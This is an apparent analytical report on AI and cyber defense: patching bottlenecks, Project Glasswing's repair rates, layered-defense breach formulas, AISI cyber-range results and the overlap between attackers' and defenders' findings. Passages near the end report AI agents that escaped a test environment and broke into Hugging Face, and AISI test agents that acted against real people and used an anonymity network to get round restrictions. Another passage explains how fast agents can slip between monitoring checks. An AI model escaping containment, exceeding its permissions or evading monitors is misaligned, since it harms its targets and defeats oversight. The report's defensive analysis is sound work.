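In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues add attackers who multiply. Once one attacker starts working on a flaw, others join, and each leaves after using it. A flaw stays open until the defender has found it, waited for a free repair team and patched it. Cosandal and colleagues calculate how many times attackers can be expected to exploit a flaw before then. In their main model, the answer is finite only if both of these conditions hold:

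discovery rate > attacker growth rate

patching capacity − arrival rate of new flaws > attacker growth rate

The conditions depend on how two quantities change as a flaw ages. The chance that the flaw is still open falls exponentially, while the number of attackers it will have if it is still open grows exponentially. When the number of attackers grows faster than the chance falls, a few long-lived flaws make the average number of attacks infinite, although most flaws would still attract a limited number. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average always stays finite.

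In the model, the defender should also first buy enough patching capacity to match the rate at which new flaws arrive, then split the remaining budget equally between faster discovery and more patching, so patching always gets the larger share. For example, if flaws arrive at a rate of 0.3 and the defender can afford a combined rate of 0.7 for discovery and patching, it should buy 0.5 of patching and 0.2 of discovery. This rule assumes that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching. If AI searches are cheap and human reviewers are expensive, the best split of money could be quite different.

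Cosandal and colleagues then assume that AI doubles both sides' abilities. Before the change, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and patching capacity exceeds arrivals by 0.20. The expected number of exploits per flaw is 34. After the change, patching capacity is still well above arrivals, but attackers grow at 0.55 and defenders discover flaws at only 0.50, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. The bottleneck in this case is discovery, which counts against the view that repair speed decides the outcome.

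However, the result depends on what AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers join but not the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves, so the growth rate of the number of attackers more than triples. If both rates doubled, the growth rate would be only 0.30, and the same formula would give about 7 expected exploits instead of 34.

### How long repairs take

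The most widely cited data on patching comes from the US telecom company Verizon. Its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). For patching times, Verizon looked at flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, from a security company that supplied some of the data, puts the increase in the median time to patch at 11 days in one year. The blog Hive Security gives the underlying figures:

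| | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catalog flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Organizations never finished most repairs, so the median presumably covers only the ones they did finish. It therefore makes patching look faster than it is.

The median organization also had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before, as the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes. If 50% more flaws each stay open a third longer, the number open at any time doubles. Verizon says there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Its researchers blame this overload more than AI-assisted attacks for the growing use of software flaws in break-ins, according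 to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The data ends about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so organizations were falling behind before the surge of AI-discovered flaws in 2026.

Attackers, meanwhile, are getting faster. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Verizon found attackers can now compromise systems within hours, down from months. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign that exploited newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. This is one unusually well-documented campaign, and the typical attack may be slower.

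For a company that takes 43 days to patch, though, it hardly matters whether attackers need a week or four hours. It is exposed for 36 days in the first case and 43 in the second. Patching in two weeks would cut that to at most 14 days. The attacker's speed matters much more to a company that patches within a day or two, because that company can finish before an attacker who needs a week but not before one who needs four hours.

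Fast patching doesn't help against the first attacks with a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, nearly half of them in products made for businesses. Once the maker releases a patch, how quickly customers install it determines how long other attackers can use the flaw.

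### Four kinds of defender

"The defender" in these models can be any of several kinds of organization with very different powers. The Cloud Security Alliance divides defenders into software makers, platform providers, ordinary companies and open-source maintainers, and expects the first two to gain the most from AI.

Software makers can change their own code. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, counting those from every source. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. However, faster repair can create more work for customers, who have to test and install each extra patch.

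Platform providers, such as cloud companies, can fix a flaw once and protect thousands of customers without those customers having to do anything. But a mistake or break-in at the provider can hurt many of them at once.

Ordinary companies mostly run software that other people wrote. They can install patches, change settings and separate systems, but they usually can't repair the code. The Alliance estimates that such a company takes 30 to 100 days to deal with a critical flaw in its own data center. Testing can take days to months and approval days to weeks, while installation may take only hours. These are a practitioner's estimates, but Verizon's figure of 43 days falls within the 30-to-100-day range. Modern cloud applications can take much less time, and old applications that staff installed by hand can take years.

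The Alliance doesn't think faster patching is enough for these companies. Without stronger barriers between systems, it says, patching faster "just helps you lose more slowly." Barriers also work against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patches can't fix.

Unlike ordinary companies, open-source maintainers can change the code, but many are volunteers with little time or money. Michał Górny, a developer of the Gentoo operating system, writes in *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026) that even after a project throws out the junk reports, someone has to decide how serious each remaining flaw is and check that the proposed fix works without breaking anything else. He adds that if a flaw has an official number and an absurdly high severity score, security scanners will flag it until the project deals with it, whatever the maintainers think of it.

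### Project Glasswing's repair rate

Project Glasswing gives the best public view of this bottleneck. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let about 50 partner organizations search their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, participants had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws they discovered in the initial period.

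Anthropic publishes counts for the open-source part only. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures on reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
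| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. The share of reports patched doubled, but the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Many of those reports don't describe flaws that need repair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% as real, but this rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this review, with a warning that some may be false. It sends some reports unchecked because maintainers ask for them that way.

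The first bottleneck comes before maintainers see the findings. Outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to the projects. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step. In May, some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported by then. Anthropic expected more patches to follow because the usual 90-day period for fixing the bugs had just begun.

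VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes and says Anthropic added just 15 in two months while its findings grew by almost 12,000. These numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better guide to repairs, but even by that count, seven in eight reports have no patch.

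VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. Since October 26, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly. KIberblick also runs a small AI search service, which checks every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration with each report. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and comes from the service's owner, but it suggests that maintainers fix more of the reported flaws when reports are better prepared. Checking each finding takes time, so the service finds far fewer flaws.

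### Can AI do the repairs?

The obvious reply to this view is that AI can write and test patches, in addition to finding flaws. In spring 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and proposes fixes. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or about 30 times the rate at which maintainers patched the flaws Glasswing found in open-source software. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

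Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a coordinated disclosure. This supports both sides of the argument, because AI can greatly speed up repair, but mainly where the people who receive the fix also have the authority to apply it. Even there, people still take part in the repair. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the tool generates instructions for a patch, which users then work through in a separate coding tool.

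Pesoli and colleagues add up the costs of a fix to show where AI can save money. They count generating candidates, checking them, preparing a patch with its tests, and getting the patch through the maintainers' review and into a release. Suppose AI produces 1,000 candidates for $5 each, of which 200 are real. An hour of checking per candidate at $100 an hour costs $100,000. Five hours per real flaw to prepare a patch cost another $100,000, and five hours of review and release work cost the same again. Each fix then costs $1,525:

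| What AI does for free | Cost per fix |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,525 |
| Generates candidates | $1,500 |
| Generates candidates and prepares patches | $1,000 |
| Generates candidates, checks them and prepares patches | $500 |

The last $500 covers the maintainers' own time. AI could reduce that cost too if maintainers trusted it to review code, but Chismon expects people to keep making that kind of decision.

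Even if AI wrote patches faster, customers would still take time to install them. If a maker takes two weeks to write a patch and a customer takes 43 days to install it, the flaw stays open for 57 days after the maker learns of it. An AI that wrote the patch in one day would reduce the total to 44 days. To shorten it much further, the customer would have to let software test and install updates with less human approval.

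Money may help where labor is the problem. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and a stronger model for Claude Security. The NCSC is also more hopeful in its work with Britain's AI Security Institute, whose *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders could use AI to harden their systems and detect threats.

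So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Glasswing has revealed. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have fixed the flaws most useful to attackers first. But attackers also have easier options, since working exploits already exist for the flaws in the government's catalog, and organizations have fully fixed only about a quarter of those.

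## Does one way in decide the contest?

An unpatched flaw may let an attacker into a company's network, but usually not straight to what the attacker wants. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's laptop has gained much less than an attacker in the weakest-link game, who wins outright by taking any one target. To steal the payroll data, the intruder still has to find the database, get hold of an account that can open it, and copy the records out before being stopped. Taking over the laptop already counts as a breach, though the company might need only an afternoon to reinstall the software.

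### Getting in and reaching the goal

Atkinson and Kress (2023), in *Resource allocation in two-layered cyber-defense*, model a common network design. An outer layer of defense stands between the internet and the machines that have to deal with it, such as mail servers. An inner layer stands between those machines and the sensitive files. The attacker must get through both layers unnoticed, and the defender wins by detecting it at either one. Each layer is a race between break-in and detection, and the attacker's chance of passing it is:

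attack speed ÷ (attack speed + detection speed)

If the speeds are equal, the attacker passes each layer half the time and both layers a quarter of the time.

In this model, the defender can focus on one layer, but the attacker has to put effort into both because it can't pass a layer it neglects. Suppose the attacker can use the same people and tools on both layers. When both sides put in full effort, it works 1.25 times as fast as the defender at the outer layer but only a quarter as fast at the inner one. The attacker then gets through 24% of the time if the defender splits its effort equally, and 20% of the time if the defender puts everything into the inner layer.

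An intruder may also settle for less than the full prize. Atkinson and Kress consider a hacker who gets through the outer layer and can either download some emails and stop, or try the inner layer and risk losing everything. The hacker should go on only if the chance of passing the inner layer is higher than the value of the emails as a share of the full prize. If the emails are worth 30% of the prize and the chance is 50%, the hacker should continue. If the defender cuts the chance to 20%, the hacker should take the emails and leave. The defender then has as many breaches as before but loses less from them on average.

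### Many paths, each with several layers

Most networks have far more than one route to anything valuable. The Cloud Security Alliance combines paths and layers in one formula. An attacker has to bypass every layer on a path, such as a spam filter, an antivirus program and a login check, but it needs only one path to work. If all the paths are equally hard:

breach probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of paths, and p is the chance of getting through any one of them, which is the product of the bypass chances of its layers. "Breach" in this formula means that the attacker reaches its objective. With three layers and a 10% chance of bypassing each, p is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time. The Alliance chose these numbers as an illustration, and the other rows in this table apply its formula to different ones:

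| Paths | Layers on each path | Chance of bypassing each layer | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 20% | 55% |
| 10 | 3 | 20% | 8% |
| 100 | 4 | 20% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10% | 9.5% |

More skillful attackers are a serious problem in this model. If AI doubles the chance of bypassing each layer, the chance of getting through any given path rises eightfold, and the breach probability rises from 9.5% to 55%. The defender can reduce it to 8% by closing 90 of the 100 paths, or to 15% by adding a fourth layer to all of them. AI also helps attackers if it only makes labor cheaper. When the chance of bypassing each layer stays at 10%, an attacker who can afford to try only ten of the 100 paths succeeds 1% of the time, and using cheap agents to try all of them raises that chance almost tenfold.

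Real attack paths differ in difficulty. In one of the Alliance's examples, an attacker who targets a company's production database directly has a one in a billion chance of success. An attacker who goes through a developer's personal computer, where the browser has stored a work password, has a 0.045% chance. More protection on the direct route would barely reduce the total risk. A login check that blocked nine out of ten uses of the stolen password would cut it by about 90%.

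Defenders can use AI to look for such paths before attackers do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a test copy of its own research platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, for under £150 in usage fees. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Blocking an attack like this is easier than building it, because the defender can stop it by fixing any one step.

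### Shared passwords and shared software

The formula assumes that bypassing one layer doesn't help an attacker bypass the next, which is false when passwords are reused. If an administrator uses one password for all three layers of a path, an attacker who steals it gets through all three, and the chance of getting through that path rises from 0.1% to 10%. With 100 such paths, each with its own reused password, a breach is practically certain.

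The formula also assumes that attacks on different paths succeed or fail independently. If all the paths run the same software, the attacks may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, an attacker who can get through one of the 100 paths can get through all of them. Trying more paths then doesn't improve the attacker's chances, so the breach probability falls from 9.5% to 0.1%, but a successful attack opens all 100 paths. The average number of open paths is 0.1 in both cases, so a defender with an additive objective loses the same amount on average, while a defender with a weakest-link objective is much better off with identical software.

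That comparison keeps p at 0.1%, which favors the defender, because attackers have more reason to study a product if one flaw in it opens a hundred paths. The Alliance points out that shared dependencies can help either side, since they also let a defender remove many paths with a single change.

### Detection reverses the roles

An intruder who has got in usually has several more steps to take. If there are ten, and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that the defender misses them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The IRA's taunt now applies to the attacker, who has to be lucky at every step. But the defender's monitoring has to be reasonably good. If the defender notices only 5% of steps, the intruder gets through unseen about 60% of the time. And if the intruder has stolen a real employee's account, every step may look like normal work, so a defender who misses one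 step will probably miss the others.

The defender also has to notice an intruder early enough to stop it. Suppose each step takes an hour and the defender needs a little over four hours to respond to an alert. Only an alert in the first five steps is early enough, so the intruder reaches its goal 33% of the time instead of 11%. An AI agent that took six minutes per step would finish in an hour. The defender would still notice it 89% of the time, but always too late. To get back to 33%, the defender would have to respond in about 25 minutes.

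Speed may also make an intruder harder to notice. In Atkinson and Kress's race, a 20% chance of detection at each step means that the attacker is four times as fast as the defender. If AI made the attacker ten times faster without speeding up detection, the chance of taking ten steps unseen would rise from 11% to 78%. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Security software often checks for signs of intrusion at intervals, so an action that starts and finishes between two checks may leave no trace.

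Where a system logs every action, however, speed doesn't hide an agent's actions, and a clumsy agent is more likely to be detected because it takes more steps. If each step has a 20% chance of being detected, an agent that needed 20 steps instead of ten would get through undetected only about 1% of the time.

Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and its move to a second machine. The fastest case took 27 seconds. A team that takes four hours to respond will usually be too late to confine an intruder to one machine, but it may still be in time to protect the payroll database. Some intruders stay much longer than four hours, including those at Equifax, who had about 11 weeks.

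### AI agents on simulated networks

AISI tests whether AI agents can complete an attack on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a small company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts (Help Net Security, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*). In May 2026, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

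Over a long chain of steps, small changes in skill or resistance have a large effect on an agent's chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish 30% of the time, and at about 98% to finish 60% of the time. A defender with a 5% chance of stopping the agent at each step would cut the newer model's success rate from 60% to about 12%. But AISI had put no active defenders or security software in these early ranges, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

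AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for corporate, management and research systems. The earlier ranges had a deliberate weak route for the models to find, and this one has none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models reached the goal, administrative control of the research systems, in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

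| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results are strong evidence that good security settings alone no longer stop the best models. They are weaker evidence about how the models would do against a company that watches its network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the range had automated protection on individual machines, but no security team or AI agent to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a router mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. Real networks contain mistakes like that too, but this one left the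 models with fewer layers to get through than AISI intended.

The median was 15.4 hours, so a team that responded to alerts within four hours would often have had time to step in, if it got an alert. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the success rate on evasion challenges rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

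Outsiders can't switch off the safeguards on OpenAI's models the way AISI did, but they can remove them from models whose weights are public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, matches Mythos, Anthropic's June model, on three of the newer, better-secured ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### What happens when something fights back

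Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran the same AI attacker against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and it had an hour to capture as many targets as it could. The researchers tried the same model and a smaller one, alias2-mini, as defenders, with almost identical results:

| Targets captured | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
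|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| Defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| Defenders covering every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. The larger network had ten web servers with the same flaw and default password, so a defender on one server closed one of ten paths. In another test, the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached.

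A single Claude agent with access to all 30 machines cost $1.31 to run and did as well as 30 separate agents, which cost $63. This weakens the argument that a defender must spread its resources thinly, at least for simple protective work. But the defenders on the larger network won by making every server unreachable, which few companies could tolerate for long.

Two larger and more realistic simulations had less uniform results. On a company network, the attacker had previously taken over 11 machines in about four hours. Against a Claude defender, it took over six in about 12 hours but still won control of the network. The defender had changed every password except the factory password on the monitoring system, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's logs. On a network shared by a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker had eventually taken over everything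 when there was no defender. With a defender, the attacker was detected after 32 minutes and fully contained after 48, and no machines were lost.

The smaller model's results show that fast detection isn't enough. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude, but it changed no passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

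Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each of these larger contests only once per defending model, so luck could explain some of the differences. The defenders also had a 30-minute head start and full documentation of the network. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes alias2-mini. Still, their results are the most direct evidence here that an active defender can change the outcome when both sides have the same AI model.

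Boboila and colleagues built BlueSTAR to speed up the response without handing everything to an AI model. Fixed rules deal immediately with familiar attacks, and a language model looks for patterns that the rules miss. In one simulated attack, the defender lost all five protected assets with the rules alone and none with the combined system. The model needs other software to condense the logs first. When the researchers gave language models the raw logs, even the best one couldn't keep up. Only 3.8% of what it flagged was correct, and running it for a year would have cost $37 million.

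### Intrusions outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations. Boboila and colleagues report that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six decision points. Anthropic said the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

Both sides of the argument can cite this campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 30 organizations had an independent 10% chance of being breached. The spies would then have a 96% chance of getting into at least one, but each organization would have a 90% chance of keeping them out. One success is enough for a spy agency that would be satisfied with any of the 30, but if it needs the files of one particular organization, it will usually fail, and the other 29 attempts don't help it.

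In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took thousands of actions over a weekend. Even if each action had only a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, 3,000 actions would have a 95% chance of raising at least one. But a company whose security staff don't work weekends might not read the alarm until Monday.

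AISI had a similar problem that month, when agents it was testing began taking unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the alert was triggered when one agent used an anonymity network to get around restrictions. AISI's monitoring had missed earlier steps, but this more conspicuous one exposed the agents. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the systems within about an hour.

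### Where each objective fits

The weakest-link objective fits when any single success gives the attacker most of what it could get. This happens when the attacker steals the only valuable secret, or when every laptop on a network leads easily to an administrator's account that controls everything else. A company with 300 systems arranged like that has to defend all of them.

The additive objective fits when each system has its own value and an intruder can't easily move on to the others. If a company splits its customer records evenly across 50 databases with different passwords, an attacker who opens one gets 2% of the records. The objective is also additive for a criminal who hijacks computers to send spam, because each computer is worth about as much as the last.

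Many companies face both at once. Suppose intruders take over ten laptops a year and each costs $20,000 to clean up, for an additive loss of $200,000. Suppose each intruder also has a 2% chance of reaching the administrator's account, which would cost the company $50 million. The yearly chance of a disaster is then 18%, and the expected loss from disasters is $10 million. If barriers between systems and a faster response cut the 2% to 0.5%, the yearly chance of a disaster falls to 5% and the expected loss to $2.5 million, although intruders still take over ten laptops a year.

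## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Barriers and monitoring limit what an intruder can do with a flaw, while a fix removes it. But a fix protects a company only from attackers who would otherwise have found that flaw. If attackers and defenders tend to find different flaws, a security team can spend a year on fixes and still leave attackers with almost as many flaws to use as before.

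### Why overlap matters

Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find 100 of them. If both search at random, the defender will find about 10 of the attacker's 100 flaws and miss about 90. If both search the same way and find the same 100, the attacker has none left to use.

Real searches probably fall in between, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If 100 of the 1,000 are easy, and each side finds 60 of those and 40 of the hard ones, they will have about 38 flaws in common. The attacker still has about 62 that the defender doesn't know about.

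A defender who faces many attackers wastes less effort than one who faces a single attacker. If ten attackers each find 100 flaws at random, about 65% of the defender's finds are flaws that at least one attacker also has. But each attacker still has about 90 flaws that the defender missed.

Overlap helps the defender more when an attack needs several flaws, because fixing any one of them can stop the attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one severe bug is usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs websites inside a restricted process that takes further flaws to escape. If an attack needs three flaws and the defender has independently found 10% of the attacker's flaws, the defender can stop 27% of such attacks. If the defender has found 38%, it can stop 76%. These figures are the best case for the defender,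 because an attacker with spare flaws can replace one that has been fixed.

### Estimates from before AI tools

The case for low overlap goes back to Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* His 2005 paper pointed out that a fix also announces the flaw to every attacker, and that many users install fixes slowly. In his model, reporting a flaw reduces the total harm only if:

chance of rediscovery × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

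Secret attacks come from the few people who know about a flaw before it is announced, and public attacks come after the announcement. If the chance of rediscovery is 10%, reporting the flaw is justified only if secret attacks would do more than nine times as much harm as public ones. If the chance is 50%, secret attacks would only have to do more harm than public ones. The condition is also much easier to meet for software that updates itself, because public attacks then have little time to do damage.

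Rescorla studied rediscovery indirectly, by testing whether discovery slows down as a product ages. He assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next, so a constant rate would suggest a supply of flaws so large that two people would rarely find the same one. Using a US government index of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003, he found no statistically significant slowdown for four operating systems with between 39 and 111 flaws each. But with so few flaws per product, he could easily have missed a real slowdown, and he claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

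The assumption of random search drew objections even before publication. In 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaws. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained 207 zero-days that a private research group had collected over 14 years, and checked how many had since become public. About 5.8% became public in a year, and fewer than 1% in the first 90 days. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which presents this work, defines a collision as a flaw that someone else has independently discovered and disclosed.

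Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the bug records of four open-source projects instead. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it separately before the public learned of it. Except for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they included only flaws of high or critical severity:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second reporter | Rediscovery rate |
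|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

When someone did find a flaw again, it usually happened quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

### Why the estimates disagree

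The gap between the two 2017 studies is widest over short periods. After three months, Herr and colleagues' rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, against less than 1% in RAND's study. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of flaw each study examined. RAND's collection was meant to resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated state, so it consisted of flaws that skilled people had found and thought worth keeping. Bug databases also contain many shallower ones. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next tier down. If this pattern holds generally, defenders' bug hunting reduces the supply of flaws available to ordinary criminals more than the supply available to intelligence services.

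The studies also count different events. RAND counted flaws that became public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry more about adversaries who find the same flaw and keep it secret. Herr and colleagues' method also misses these discoveries because it relies on bug reports, which criminals and spies don't file. It also stops counting when a patch comes out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that the developers have already fixed.

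Poor records can also hide rediscovery. Two teams found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Other errors push the estimate up. Some researchers look where a well-known colleague has just found something, so their discoveries aren't independent. Herr and colleagues' first estimate for Firefox was 17.1%, and it fell to 14% when they checked that the duplicates were severe flaws reported by different people.

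Even a perfect count would not show how similar the two searches were, because the rediscovery rate also depends on how many flaws the other side has found. In the 1,000-flaw example, random search would produce a 10% rate if the other side had found 100 flaws and a 50% rate if it had found 500. Rates from the 2010s therefore partly reflect how hard people were searching at the time, and they can't be applied to AI agents that search much harder.

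### Evidence from AI models

AI could increase overlap by increasing the amount of searching, as well as by making the two sides search more alike. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested using data on how often automated tools find the same flaws to judge whether automation would help attackers or defenders. Such data is still scarce, and there seems to be no good public measurement of how often attackers' and defenders' agents find the same flaws.

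*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small test on the blog *I've done some things*, checked whether other models could find nine flaws that Anthropic had credited to its Mythos model. Each model was given the unpatched code and told which file to examine, but not what to look for, and had one attempt per flaw. GPT 5.5 and MiMo each found four of the nine. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, also found four, but it had extra attempts because its software kept crashing. One of those extra attempts found a hard flaw that only Claude Opus had found until then.

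With nine flaws, a score of four is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 79%. The test also lacks a second run of Mythos. Mythos scores nine out of nine by definition, because the test uses flaws it found, but a fresh run might miss several of them. Without a second run, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from differences between models and how much from luck.

A defender's prospects depend on whether a model misses flaws by chance or because it is unable to find them. Suppose two models each find 40% of a product's flaws in one run. The first has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw on each run, so five runs would find about 92% of them. The second finds the same 40% however often it runs. If the attacker and the defender each run the first model once, the defender will miss, on average, 60% of the flaws the attacker finds, whereas with the second model it will miss none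 of them. Gemma's extra find is a hint that some misses are due to chance. If so, a defender who can run the model more times than its attackers gets most of the benefit of finding the same flaws they do.

Bug reports from outsiders could provide better data. Mozilla said in May that the number of these reports had risen significantly in the previous few months, and its system has to remove duplicates of known issues. But its published totals count distinct bugs, so they don't show how many people reported the same one. Pesoli and colleagues include removing duplicates in the work of checking AI findings, but don't estimate how common duplicates are. If a large project published the share of AI-assisted reports that are duplicates, it would be the modern equivalent of Herr and colleagues' table, though it would still cover only people who report what they find.

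Another measure of overlap is how many AI-discovered flaws attackers were already using. Mozilla reserves its "critical" rating for severe bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to have exploited. It gave that rating to none of the 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had exploited almost none of the published flaws credited to Anthropic. Both findings suggest that AI-discovered flaws overlap little with those used in attacks that defenders have noticed. They are much weaker evidence about the flaws that attackers hold in reserve or use without being caught, which were the subject of RAND's study.

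### Do the flaws run out?

Overlap would stop mattering if defenders found every flaw in a product. Firefox provides the best series of AI scans of one product:

| 2026 | Model | Firefox flaws |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 |
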